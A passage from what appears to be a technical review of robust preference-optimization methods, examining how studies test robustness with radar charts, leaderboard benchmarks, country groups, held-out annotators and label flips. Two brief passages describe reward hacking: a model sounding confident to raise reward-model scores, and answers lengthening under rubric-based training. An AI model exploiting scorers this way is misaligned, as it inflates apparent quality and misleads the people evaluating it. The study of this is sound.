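| Scores used in training | Test scores also used in training | Test scores left out |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) and complexity (HelpSteer) | None | All five |
| Helpfulness (UltraFeedback) and coherence (HelpSteer) | Coherence | The other four |
| Correctness and helpfulness (both HelpSteer) | Correctness, helpfulness | Coherence, honesty, overall score |

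In radar charts, both robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, beat DPO on all five scores for all three training pairs. Xu and colleagues interpret this as strong generalization to preferences that differ from the training signal.

The third training pair, correctness and helpfulness, makes that reading doubtful. The robust methods also lead on these two scores, which were used in training, so their robustness gain could be zero. Computing the gain would require dividing each score by its standard deviation to put seen and unseen scores in the same units, but the charts don't include the numbers needed to do this.

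The length of training may also have put DPO at a disadvantage, because the radar charts compare all methods after four passes. In a separate experiment on the same 1B model, described later in this section, Xu and colleagues saved DPO after two, four and six passes. The two-pass version, which they call early stopping, had benchmark scores equal to or slightly better than those of the four-pass version.

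An appendix repeats the emotion test's weight sweep with ArmoRM scores. Training used three pairs of scores, always at $\alpha=0.5$: honesty with complexity, helpfulness with coherence, and truthfulness with complexity. Evaluation used seven weights from 0 to 1. WDPO and KLDPO clearly outperformed DPO toward both ends of that range for honesty with complexity. WDPO was particularly robust for helpfulness with coherence, and both methods were particularly robust for truthfulness with complexity.

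Starting from the middle has an odd consequence. As in the emotion test, the difference between two methods is a straight line in $\alpha$. If the robust method leads by $d_1$ at $\alpha=1$ and by $d_2$ at $\alpha=0$, it must lead by the average of the two at $\alpha=0.5$. Its robustness gains at the two ends are then

$$d_1-\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_2-\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}=-\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

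The gains in the two directions always cancel out. For example, leads of 0.04 and 0.02 give gains of 0.01 and −0.01. No method, however robust, can have a positive gain in both directions in this test, so a lead at both ends can only be evidence of a better model overall.

### The version with 128 test prompts

Sahu and Wells repeated the five-score test with their own methods alongside DPO, WDPO and KLDPO, using 128 test prompts. They list honesty, coherence and the overall score as unseen, which implies that they trained on correctness and helpfulness. They describe this pair as equally weighted but also give the training weight as $\alpha=0.1$, which is inconsistent. In their charts, DPO's performance drops noticeably on the unseen scores, WDPO and KLDPO do somewhat better, and the robust versions of REBEL do better still.

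They treat a larger shaded area as a sign of greater robustness. With scores $s_1,\dots,s_5$ on five evenly spaced axes, the area of the polygon is

$$\tfrac12\sin(72^\circ)\,(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+s_4s_5+s_5s_1).$$

Raising every score by 10% enlarges the polygon's area by 21%, even though robustness has not changed. The area also depends on the order of the axes. If a model scores 1 on two axes and 0.5 on the other three, its polygon is 11% larger when the two high scores are on adjacent axes than when they are not.

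The differences between methods are probably small compared with the length of an axis. In *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the inner workings of reward models, the average gap between ArmoRM's scores for two contrasting answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the quality in which the answers differed. If the difference between two methods varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over 128 prompts has a standard error of 0.009 and a 95% interval of ±0.017. A lead of 0.05 would be clear, but one of 0.01 could easily be chance.

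### How new is an unseen score?

Leaving a score out of training creates a preference shift only if that score ranks some answers differently from the training scores, but some of ArmoRM's scores are near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues write that HelpSteer's correctness is quite similar to UltraFeedback's truthfulness, and that they kept them separate because different judges rated them under different rubrics. Training on truthfulness and testing on correctness therefore changes the rater, from GPT-4 to human annotators, more than it changes the standard. The overall score is hardly unseen either, because it is a weighted sum of all 19 scores, including the two used in training.

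Even scores with different names may mostly measure whether an answer is good. A simple model makes this precise. Let $q$ be the general quality of an answer, and write each score, in units of its standard deviation, as

$$s_k=a_k\,q+\sqrt{1-a_k^2}\;e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is whatever is particular to score $k$ and is independent of everything else. The correlation between scores $j$ and $k$ is then $a_ja_k$. If $a_k=0.9$ for every score, all the correlations are 0.81. A training method that raises $q$ by 0.3 raises every score by 0.27, whether or not it was used in training. Its polygon expands evenly in all directions, just as the radar charts show, because the answers improved in a way that every score rewards.

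The correlation also determines how often the two scores rank a pair of answers differently. If the gaps between two answers on the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $c$, the rankings differ with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. At a correlation of 0.9, they differ for 14% of pairs, so testing on a score that correlates this closely with the training score leaves 86% of preferences unchanged. The rankings differ for 33% of pairs at a correlation of 0.5 and 50% at zero.

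*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports correlations for one pair of qualities, helpfulness and verbosity. The correlation is 0.26 in the dataset's own ratings, but −0.07 and −0.16 in two measurements that use ArmoRM's scores for answers from a single reference model. The ArmoRM results are far from the strong link with verbosity that Wang and colleagues describe, and the choice of answers may explain the difference. UltraFeedback contains answers from many language models, and if the weaker models write short, poor answers, length and quality rise together in the pooled data. Answers from a single model vary less in general quality, so the part of each score that is specific to one quality has more effect on the correlation.

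The same paper reports conflict rates of 16% and 23% between helpfulness and verbosity. When the verbosity score is reversed to favor brevity, the rates become 84% and 77%. Each original rate and its reversed counterpart add up to 100%, as they should if a conflict is a pair of answers on which the two objectives disagree. Helpfulness and verbosity therefore agree on roughly four in five pairs in that dataset, even though they are very different objectives, and a preference for brevity would reverse most of the helpfulness preferences. Training on helpfulness and testing on brevity would be a large shift, and ArmoRM already supplies the scores needed for both.

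*HelpSteer2* rates verbosity relative to what the prompt requested, from 0 for an answer that is as concise as it could be to 4 for one that is particularly long, so two equally long answers to different prompts can get different ratings. *PIKA* (2025), which builds training data from synthetic prompts, measured length itself and found a mild preference for longer answers. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, length had a correlation of 0.31 with the reward score, and the longest answer scored highest 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

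Two scores can be strongly linked across trained models even if they correlate only weakly across individual answers. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* also trained models on helpfulness combined with a preference for brevity. Among those trained with the longer length limit, average verbosity ranged from 0.27 to 0.52, and average helpfulness rose with it from 0.54 to 0.67. In the models trained to be more verbose, helpfulness stayed between 0.65 and 0.67 while verbosity reached 0.61. ArmoRM's helpfulness score thus penalizes very short answers heavily and long ones hardly at all. If a model trained with a robust method writes longer answers than one trained with DPO, it could score higher on several axes of a radar chart for that reason alone.

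Comparing the existing test scores could show, without a new experiment, whether answer length contributes to a method's lead. The overall score corrects for verbosity and the other four don't, so a smaller lead on the overall score would suggest that length contributes. Average answer lengths would help too.

Safety may be a better candidate for a different standard. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in preference training, found that a harmlessness reward model had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and that training with it did not lengthen answers. The paper suggests that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. ArmoRM has a safety score, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells include it among the five.

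### One reward model for labels and grades

ArmoRM both supplied the training labels and scored the trained models. All 19 scores are weighted sums of the same numbers $f(x,y)$, so they can share the same mistakes. If training changes the average $f$ of a model's answers by $\Delta f$, an unseen score with weights $w_k$ changes by $w_k^\top\Delta f$. Suppose one component of $f$ responds to a confident tone, and most scores give it a positive weight. A model that learns to sound confident will then improve on most scores, seen and unseen, even if its answers are no more correct.

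*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect with a different scorer, a list of items that a good answer should contain. As the share of satisfied items rose during training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The paper presents this as a correlation and does not claim that the scoring caused the growth. Longer answers satisfy more items but also make more factual claims, each of which may be wrong. A second list of the same kind, left out of training, would probably also have shown an improvement.

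All the methods learned from ArmoRM's labels, so this problem doesn't by itself explain why the robust methods beat DPO, but it does limit what we can conclude from their lead. On the third training pair, DPO did worse than the robust methods on the same scores used to label its training data, which suggests that it overfitted the stored pairs. A method that overfits less will produce answers that ArmoRM scores higher, but those scores alone can't show whether anyone else would prefer the answers too.

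Grading the same answers with an independent reward model, or with people, would help. The choice of labeller may matter less than the overlap between labeller and grader. *PIKA* compared training data selected by two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-V2. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test that reports judge win rates, the resulting models had length-adjusted win rates of 29.9% and 31.0%, respectively. The comparison involves no robust method, but it shows that adding an outside grader takes little extra work.

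### Leaderboard scores as evidence of generalization

Xu and colleagues also evaluated their methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks that the company Hugging Face assembled. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MATH contains hard competition problems, MuSR has puzzles set in long stories, BBH has reasoning tasks, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects.

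For this test, each model wrote ten answers to every HelpSteer2 prompt, and ArmoRM's overall score picked the best and the worst as a training pair. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes, with only DPO and KLDPO at the largest size, Llama-3.1-8B. Jian and Yang later trained the same three models with DPO and their own method, TPO, also on ArmoRM's best and worst answers but with prompts from UltraFeedback. These are the scores for the 8B model, in percent:

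| Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 | 36.8 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 72 | 51 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 37 | 41.2 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 | 42.0 |
| DPO (Jian and Yang) | 75.4 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 | 41.8 |
| TPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 79.6 | 51.7 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 43.0 |

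KLDPO scores much higher than Xu and colleagues' DPO on IFEval and MATH, but its average is about the same as that of Jian and Yang's DPO, which starts from the same model and averages 41.8 with their data and settings. Jian and Yang's DPO beats Xu and colleagues' DPO by 13 points on IFEval and by 16 or 17 on MATH. These differences are far larger than any robust method's gain over DPO in Jian and Yang's own 8B comparison, where the largest lead is 4.2 points.

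Neither paper's leaderboard tables include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was before preference training, so they don't show directly whether KLDPO added ability or DPO destroyed it. Several details suggest that DPO destroyed it. Xu and colleagues' DPO model fell from 62% on IFEval after two passes to 53% after four, so continued training was making it worse. It solved only 5% of prealgebra problems, while the 1B model solved 19% after the same treatment, and the larger model is unlikely to have started out behind the smaller one. KLDPO solved 41% or 42%. It seems much more likely that KLDPO preserved what the 8B model already knew than that pairs of chat answers taught it that much algebra. The DPO model may even have kept some of the knowledge but stopped writing its answers in the form that the benchmark recognizes.

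The settings may explain the damage. Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, a very weak penalty, while Jian and Yang used 0.1 and trained for a single pass. Jian and Yang's learning rate was ten times higher, however, so their training was not gentler in every respect. KLDPO is also extreme at such low temperatures. At $\tau=0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 above that of the other 127 pairs in a batch gets more than 99% of the weight. Once the model ranks a pair about as confidently as the rest, that pair has almost no further influence, which probably keeps the model closer to where it started.

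By the idealized calculation for the emotion test, if labels were drawn at random, KLDPO at $\tau=0.005$ would have the same target as DPO with $\beta$ about 200 times larger, here 2 instead of 0.01. The labels in this test come from ranking, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly, but it still makes sense to use the control proposed for the emotion test, ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$. Jian and Yang's DPO run is a rough version of that control and does about as well as KLDPO.

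On MuSR, by contrast, KLDPO scores 8 to 10 points below Xu and colleagues' DPO, with nearly all of the gap in two of the three kinds of puzzle. KLDPO scores 26% on object placements, compared with 40% for DPO, and between 24% and 28% on team allocation, compared with 35%. Jian and Yang's DPO lies in between at 38%, so DPO may have raised the score where KLDPO did not, or KLDPO may have lowered it. The original model's score would help show which happened.

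Results on the smaller models were mixed. On the 3B model, KLDPO scored 74% on IFEval, compared with 55% for Xu and colleagues' DPO and 61.5% for Jian and Yang's, so different DPO settings did not close the gap. On the 1B model, Xu and colleagues found that WDPO did slightly better than DPO on IFEval, scoring between 49% and 52% while DPO scored 48%. When Jian and Yang ran WDPO with their own data, it scored 47.9% to DPO's 51.3%, and its mean over the six benchmarks was 28.0, compared with 28.3 for DPO.

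### Why ability benchmarks contain no preference shift

A problem in MATH has the same correct answer for every user, so the benchmark's scoring doesn't change when a population that likes short answers replaces one that likes long answers. The same is true of IFEval, where a program counts the words. Neither benchmark has contested pairs, because neither contains the preferences of different groups.

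The prompts change from chat requests to exam questions between training and testing, and the task changes too. KLDPO and WDPO use ambiguity sets around the whole joint distribution, so in principle they cover some changes of prompt. But KLDPO's set only allows reweighting of the HelpSteer2 chat prompts, so it can't cover competition problems that aren't already among them.

The leaderboard also lacks an unshifted condition, so its scores can't be used to calculate a robustness gain. Xu and colleagues could have graded the same models on held-out HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's overall score, but that score measures reward, which can't be subtracted from a percentage of correct answers.

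Jian and Yang conclude more modestly from their own leaderboard scores that TPO largely preserves general capabilities, with its clearest improvements on IFEval. Any method of preference training should be checked for this, since adapting well to changing preferences would not make up for losing an ability such as arithmetic.

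## Reweighting or holding out groups of annotators

Real annotators can supply a preference shift without a scoring formula. If people in different countries prefer different answers, a researcher can change each country's share of the data, or leave a country out of training and test on it afterwards. Ramesh and colleagues applied the first design to preference optimization in 2024, in what they believed was the field's first study of robustness across groups. The second design, which resembles using a model with a new population, is much rarer.

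### Five countries in a multiple-choice survey

GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues published in 2023, has 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, with the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues used its data from Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

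For each question and country, the most popular option became the preferred answer, and another option, picked at random, became the rejected one. Each prompt is a question about the opinion of a named country's people, with a list of options, and the model answers with a single letter. The examples were split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model first learned to produce the letter of the most popular option, and this version served as the reference policy.

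The preference training then used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right],$$

where $h$ is the DPO margin divided by $\beta$. Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed target, which is 50 at the paper's setting of $\beta=0.01$. Ramesh and colleagues tried their group-robust version of DPO only on synthetic data, so the country experiment is strictly a test of robust IPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is confusing because the same letters usually stand for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm in which a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt.)

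### How the group weights change

The algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each country. At every step it draws a country in proportion to its number of examples, then draws an example from that country and computes its loss $\ell$. It multiplies the country's weight by an amount that grows with the loss,

$$w_g\leftarrow w_g\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right),$$

and rescales all the weights to sum to one. $N_g$ is the number of examples from country $g$, $N$ is the total and $\eta$ is a step size. The model's own update is then multiplied by $Nw_g/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that small countries come up less often.

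A country's weight therefore depends on its whole history of losses. If two countries start with equal weights and have average losses $L_g$ and $L_h$ at each step, the ratio of their weights is roughly $\exp\big(\eta\sum_t(L_g-L_h)\big)$. At the initial step size of $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$, a country whose loss stays 200 above another's for 10,000 steps ends up with 2.7 times the weight. Since $h$ starts at 0 and the loss starts at $50^2=2{,}500$, a difference of 200 is not extreme.

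### Worst-country loss and accuracy

Ramesh and colleagues found that the robust method had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, averaged over five random seeds. They give the results in charts, without a table of values. The worst-group losses are about 1,600 to 2,000 and the worst-group accuracies about 70% to 75%, which suggests that accuracy improved by a few points.

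Groups 2 and 5 did worst, and the algorithm raised their weights at the expense of the other three. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan. Japan had more data than any other country, so a shortage of examples can't explain its result. The reference policy did poorly on both groups before preference training began, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

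Their synthetic experiments use two groups and 300 preference pairs to separate the two causes. When the groups differed only in size, with 80% and 20% of the data, weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as the robust method. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, the robust method did clearly better. They say it offers no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups are equal in size and difficulty.

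I would put more trust in the accuracy than in the loss.

The IPO loss falls whenever $h$ moves closer to 50, even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Losses of 1,600 and 2,000 correspond to typical distances of 40 and about 45 from that target, so both methods had moved only a small part of the way to it. The robust method had twice the learning rate of ordinary IPO, $6\times10^{-5}$ against $3\times10^{-5}$. The paper gives these as the best settings for each method, but a model that moves faster toward the target could have a lower loss in every country without being any fairer between them. Running ordinary IPO at both learning rates and reporting both results would show whether the learning rate explains the difference in loss.

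### Predicting an opinion and preferring an answer

Because the prompt names the country, the model can learn one answer for Nigeria and the opposite answer for Japan. Changing the countries' shares is then a prompt shift by the definitions used so far, because questions about Nigeria become more or less common but the preferred answer to each stays the same. Chatbot users rarely begin by saying whose opinions they want to hear, and without that information the model would have to learn a single answer for groups that prefer different ones.

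The task is also closer to prediction than to preference. A person in Japan could look up what most Egyptians told a survey. Someone who holds the majority view may still want a chatbot to explain several views. The labels also discard the share of people who chose the most common answer, so a country that splits 40/30/30 over three options produces the same preferred answer as one that splits 90/5/5.

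Free-text answers differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in opinion, and a model that writes its own text can give an answer that isn't among the options. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) turned the GlobalOpinionQA options into written opinions and trained models to produce them. In one example, 56% of the population held the most common belief. The DPO model leaned toward that belief but also wrote a neutral opinion that was not among the beliefs recorded for the question. A test that compares two given option letters can't detect this kind of error.

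### What no reweighting can reach

All five test countries were also training countries. The worst-group score corresponds to a population entirely from one of them, so the experiment changes the proportions of known groups without introducing new ones. This matches the method's ambiguity set, which contains only the mixtures of the training groups.

Suppose that three groups see the same prompt, with no group named in it, and prefer the first of two answers at rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that sum to one, the overall rate is

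$$0.8\,w_1+0.6\,w_2+0.5\,w_3,$$

which always lies between 0.5 and 0.8. A fourth group that prefers the first answer at a rate of 0.2 is outside this range, and no choice of weights reproduces it.

Robust training may still help the fourth group a little. Let $q=\sigma(\text{margin})$ be the probability that the model implicitly assigns to the first answer winning. A group with rate $p$ then has an average DPO loss of $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. With equal weights, DPO settles at the average rate, $q=0.63$. Worst-case training settles at $q=0.5$, a margin of zero, because at any higher value the third group has the largest loss, and reducing that loss lowers $q$.

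| Group | Rate | Loss under DPO | Loss under group-robust DPO | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Held out | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The held-out group's loss falls by 0.20, about half the reduction that perfect knowledge of its preferences would achieve. It falls because the robust model favors neither answer, which raises the first group's loss. The margin never becomes negative, because no mixture of the training groups prefers the second answer. On this pair the robust model would therefore have a lower held-out loss than DPO but no higher preference accuracy. Enlarging the ambiguity set to include 0.2 wouldn't change this, since the best worst-case margin would still be zero.

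Reweighting is also limited because the same weights apply to every pair. Suppose group A prefers the first answer at a rate of 0.9 on two different questions, and group B at a rate of 0.1 on both. A new group with a rate of 0.9 on the first question and 0.1 on the second is within the training groups' range on each question, but no single set of weights matches both rates, because the first requires all the weight on group A and the second requires all of it on group B. With three training groups, only two weights can vary freely, however many pairs the data contain.

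### Tests on people left out of training

Researchers who build personalized reward models regularly test them on people outside the training data. Many use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained one reward model on the pooled choices of some participants and tested it on others. *LoRe* (2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) give their models a few choices from each new person before the test. Both papers also use Reddit TLDR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

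| Study | Data | People in training | People left out | Choices available from each new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | PRISM | 1,113 | 278 | None |
| *LoRe* | PRISM | 643 | 643 | About 4 |
| *LoRe* | Reddit TLDR | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| *One Adapts to Any* | PRISM | Half of 1,287 | The other half | Part of about 6 dialogues |
| *One Adapts to Any* | Reddit TLDR | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Raj's model ranked 64.0% of the left-out participants' 5,402 pairs correctly. Raj also reports a pair accuracy of 68.3% for a cohort of 1,394 participants, most of whom had supplied training data. Part of the 4-point difference may arise because the model had no training data from the left-out participants, but the two tests were constructed differently, and the second may include choices that the reward model was trained on.

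Personalized models can lose more accuracy on new people. *LoRe* found that VPL, a method that infers a hidden profile for each user, performed well on people in its training data and significantly worse on new ones. *LoRe*'s accuracy on new people rose steadily as it received more of their choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports accuracy on seen users, accuracy on unseen users, and the average of the two. The separate figures are more informative than the average, because a model that scores 75% on seen users and 55% on unseen users has the same average as one that scores 65% on both.

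Most of these experiments test adaptation. A robust DPO model has to serve new people without seeing any of their choices, so of the results above, only Raj's 64% comes from a comparable situation. None of the experiments trains a robust variant of DPO, so they can't show whether one would reduce the drop.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that no two PRISM users share a prompt, so leaving out a person also leaves out that person's prompts. The paper adapted the dataset and divided it into a training set and three others: the same users with new prompts, new users with the same prompts, and new users with new prompts. If the prompts are equally hard, the difference in accuracy between the two sets with new prompts is due to the users. This neatly separates a preference shift from a prompt shift, although the paper learns the new users' preferences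 from their responses to the training prompts before testing on the new ones.

A small drop in performance on held-out annotators may also mean that the answers gave them little to disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when they sampled sets of four answers from language models in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values. They also found that standard methods, including DPO, could not learn preferences for traditional or secular values from PRISM's answers. Two groups that disagree strongly about religion can still rank a pair of secular answers the same way, which makes a held-out group look easy to serve.

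### Leaving out a person or a whole country

In the earlier wine-stain example, 90% of one group and 20% of another preferred the full page of steps, and the first group made up 80% of the annotators. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of the annotators for testing, both the training and test populations are expected to prefer the page 76% of the time, so the test uses new people without a shift in preferences. Holding out the whole second group instead changes the rates to 90% in training and 20% in testing.

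Holding out random users tests whether a model has learned its population's preferences or memorized particular people. Raj's split was stratified to keep the training and held-out users similar in composition, which removes even the accidental differences between them. An accuracy of 64% on these held-out users is therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict the preferences of people from a country absent from the data.

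Raj estimated how each participant used the 0–100 rating scale and compared the results with six characteristics, including region, age and politics. After correction for multiple comparisons, only gender had a detectable effect, explaining 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings were in general. This finding leaves open whether people in different countries rank answers differently, because a person who rates everything 10 points higher still prefers the same answer.

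*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. A reward model fine-tuned on one country's preferences predicted them better than the global model it started from, and the paper's own method improved on ordinary fine-tuning in six of seven countries. A model facing a held-out country would lack this information. In *PLURAL* (2026), people in India, Japan and Brazil compared a value-trained model with the untuned original without knowing which was which. The estimated probability of preferring the trained model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference from chance was not significant. Neither result compares a model trained with a country's data to the same model trained without it, so neither measures how much worse a model does when a country is held out.

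In work on robustness, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, warn that a good average can hide failure for particular annotators. Their loss can also penalize uneven results across annotators. They report improvement on held-out categories, but these are kinds of harm, not groups of people. No published test of a robust DPO variant appears to have held out a whole group of annotators and then measured the model on that group.

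Such a test could use Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues released with 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 sets of answers. An experimenter could train DPO and a robust variant on all five countries, train both again without India, and test all four models on Indian comparisons kept out of every training set. The robustness gain would be the robust method's lead over DPO when India is missing minus its lead when India is included. Both training sets should have the same number of comparisons, since otherwise the models trained without India could also do worse because they had less data.

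Repeating this for each country gives five gains, and five is a small sample of the world's countries. For instance, gains of 3, −1, 4, 0 and 2 points average 1.6. If the five countries were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gain would run from about −1 to 4 points, even with each country's gain known exactly.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, and a minimum picks out bad luck as well as bad performance. With $K$ groups that all have the same true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test pairs each, the expected lowest score is approximately

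$$p-c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_K$ is 1.16 for five groups and 1.87 for twenty. The estimate is therefore biased downward, and the bias grows as groups become smaller or more numerous.

The 10% test split that Ramesh and colleagues used leaves about 57 examples each for Nigeria and Egypt, 38 for India, 31 for China and 71 for Japan. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error ranges from 5.1 points for Japan to 7.8 for China. If the true accuracy were 75% in every country, the lowest of the five measured accuracies would be about 68% on average. Averaging over training seeds doesn't remove this sampling error if every seed uses the same test examples.

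Both methods' scores have this bias, but subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel it. Suppose each group has 50 test pairs, and ordinary training has true accuracies of 80% in four groups and 65% in the fifth, while robust training has 75% in all five. The true worst-group improvement is 10 points. Under ordinary training, the fifth group nearly always has the lowest score, so the expected minimum is about 64.5%. Under robust training, any of the five can come last by chance, and the expected minimum is about 68%. The measured improvement is therefore only 3 or 4 points on average. Small test groups can hide much of the benefit of equalizing accuracy across groups, so the real benefit in the country experiment could be larger than the charts show.

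An experimenter can avoid the selection effect by finding the worst group on the validation data and reporting that group's accuracy on the test data. If the validation groups are small, this method will sometimes pick the wrong group and overestimate the worst group's accuracy. Larger groups reduce both problems.

The pairs also need to be independent, but answers from different countries to the same survey question are not. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which concerns the other GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), handles this well with GlobalOpinionQA. It assigns each question entirely to training or testing, so a question can't appear in training for Nigeria and in testing for Egypt. It has 1,154 test items and computes confidence intervals by resampling questions together with all their countries.

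Treating each person as a group makes the problem much worse. Suppose 643 people have four test pairs each and a model's true accuracy is 65% for each person. The model would get all four of a person's pairs wrong with probability $0.35^4=1.5\%$, so it would score zero on about ten people by chance, and the worst-user accuracy would be 0% for almost any method. Reddit TLDR is better suited to this measure because its 40 users in *One Adapts to Any* supplied about 3,750 labelled pairs each. Even 1,000 test pairs per person would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

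## Flipping labels in the training data

Random label flips are the easiest simulation to run, because they require neither a scoring formula nor new annotators. The researcher swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a share $\varepsilon$ of the training pairs and leaves the test set clean. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) fixed the random seed for the swaps so that every method trained on the same corrupted data.

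### What random flips do to a preference

Let $P$ be the probability that the population prefers the first of two answers. Rearranging the random-flip formula from the first section gives

$$P_{\text{flip}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{flip}}-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so $P_{\text{flip}}$ is on the same side of one half as $P$, and the majority preference stays the same.

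For a pair with $P=0.8$, 80 of 100 labels favor the first answer and 20 the second. A flip rate of 0.3 moves 24 labels from the first answer to the second and 6 the other way, which leaves 62 for the first. The margin at which DPO would settle falls from $\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39$ to $\log\frac{0.62}{0.38}=0.49$. Detecting the majority with the same confidence also takes about nine times as many labels.

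A change of population has no such limit. In the wine-stain example, changing the mix of annotators cut support for the full page of steps from 76% to 34%. Random flips could do that only at a rate of 0.81. A new population can also hold some preferences more strongly than the old one did, which flips can't reproduce because they pull every preference toward 50%.

With unlimited data and a flexible model, randomly flipping labels with probability below one half would not reduce DPO's preference accuracy, because that measure depends only on the sign of the margin. Flips do harm because data is limited. Most pairs have a single label, so the model has to average out the errors over similar pairs, and if it trains for long enough it may memorize the errors instead.

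### Correcting the loss

The first corrections assumed a known flip rate. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, smooths the labels by training on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite. A year later, Chowdhury and colleagues published robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the opposite label instead. Write $\phi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. Since $\phi(-m)=\phi(m)+m$, both simplify:

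$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)+\varepsilon\phi(-m)=\phi(m)+\varepsilon m,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)-\varepsilon\phi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\phi(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The two methods adjust DPO in opposite directions. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, cDPO adds a penalty of 0.3 times the margin, and rDPO adds a bonus of 0.75 times the margin. Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels, so the ideal margin in the example returns to 1.39. The flips already shrink the margin, and training with cDPO on the same flipped labels shrinks it again, to 0.19. For positive margins, the cDPO penalty has the same form as the one Jian and Yang derived from a worst-case argument.

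The correction in rDPO is accurate only on average, and only if the assumed flip rate is right. Because of the bonus, the loss on a single stored label falls without limit as the margin grows, so a model that memorizes individual pairs can become extremely confident in the flipped ones too.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on generating text with a chosen sentiment and on single-turn dialogue. In the sentiment test, DPO-type methods trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step. At a flip rate of 0.4, which shrinks each preference's distance from 50% to a fifth of its original size, DPO's performance deteriorated but rDPO's held steady throughout training. With an assumed flip rate of 0.1, rDPO scored 24.3 to DPO's 22.2 in one comparison and 51.2 to 45.8 in another.

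*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which doesn't need the flip rate as an input. It weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ a temperature, so the pairs that the model fits worst count least. In an experiment on IMDB film reviews, the paper also adds poor text from an untuned GPT-2-large to the supervised training that comes before DPO. This damages the starting model but leaves the preference pairs intact, so it isn't a flip test. DPO then earned less reward than it did without the poor text at the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from its reference policy, until the two models converged at a divergence of about 10.

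### The PLC-DPO benchmark

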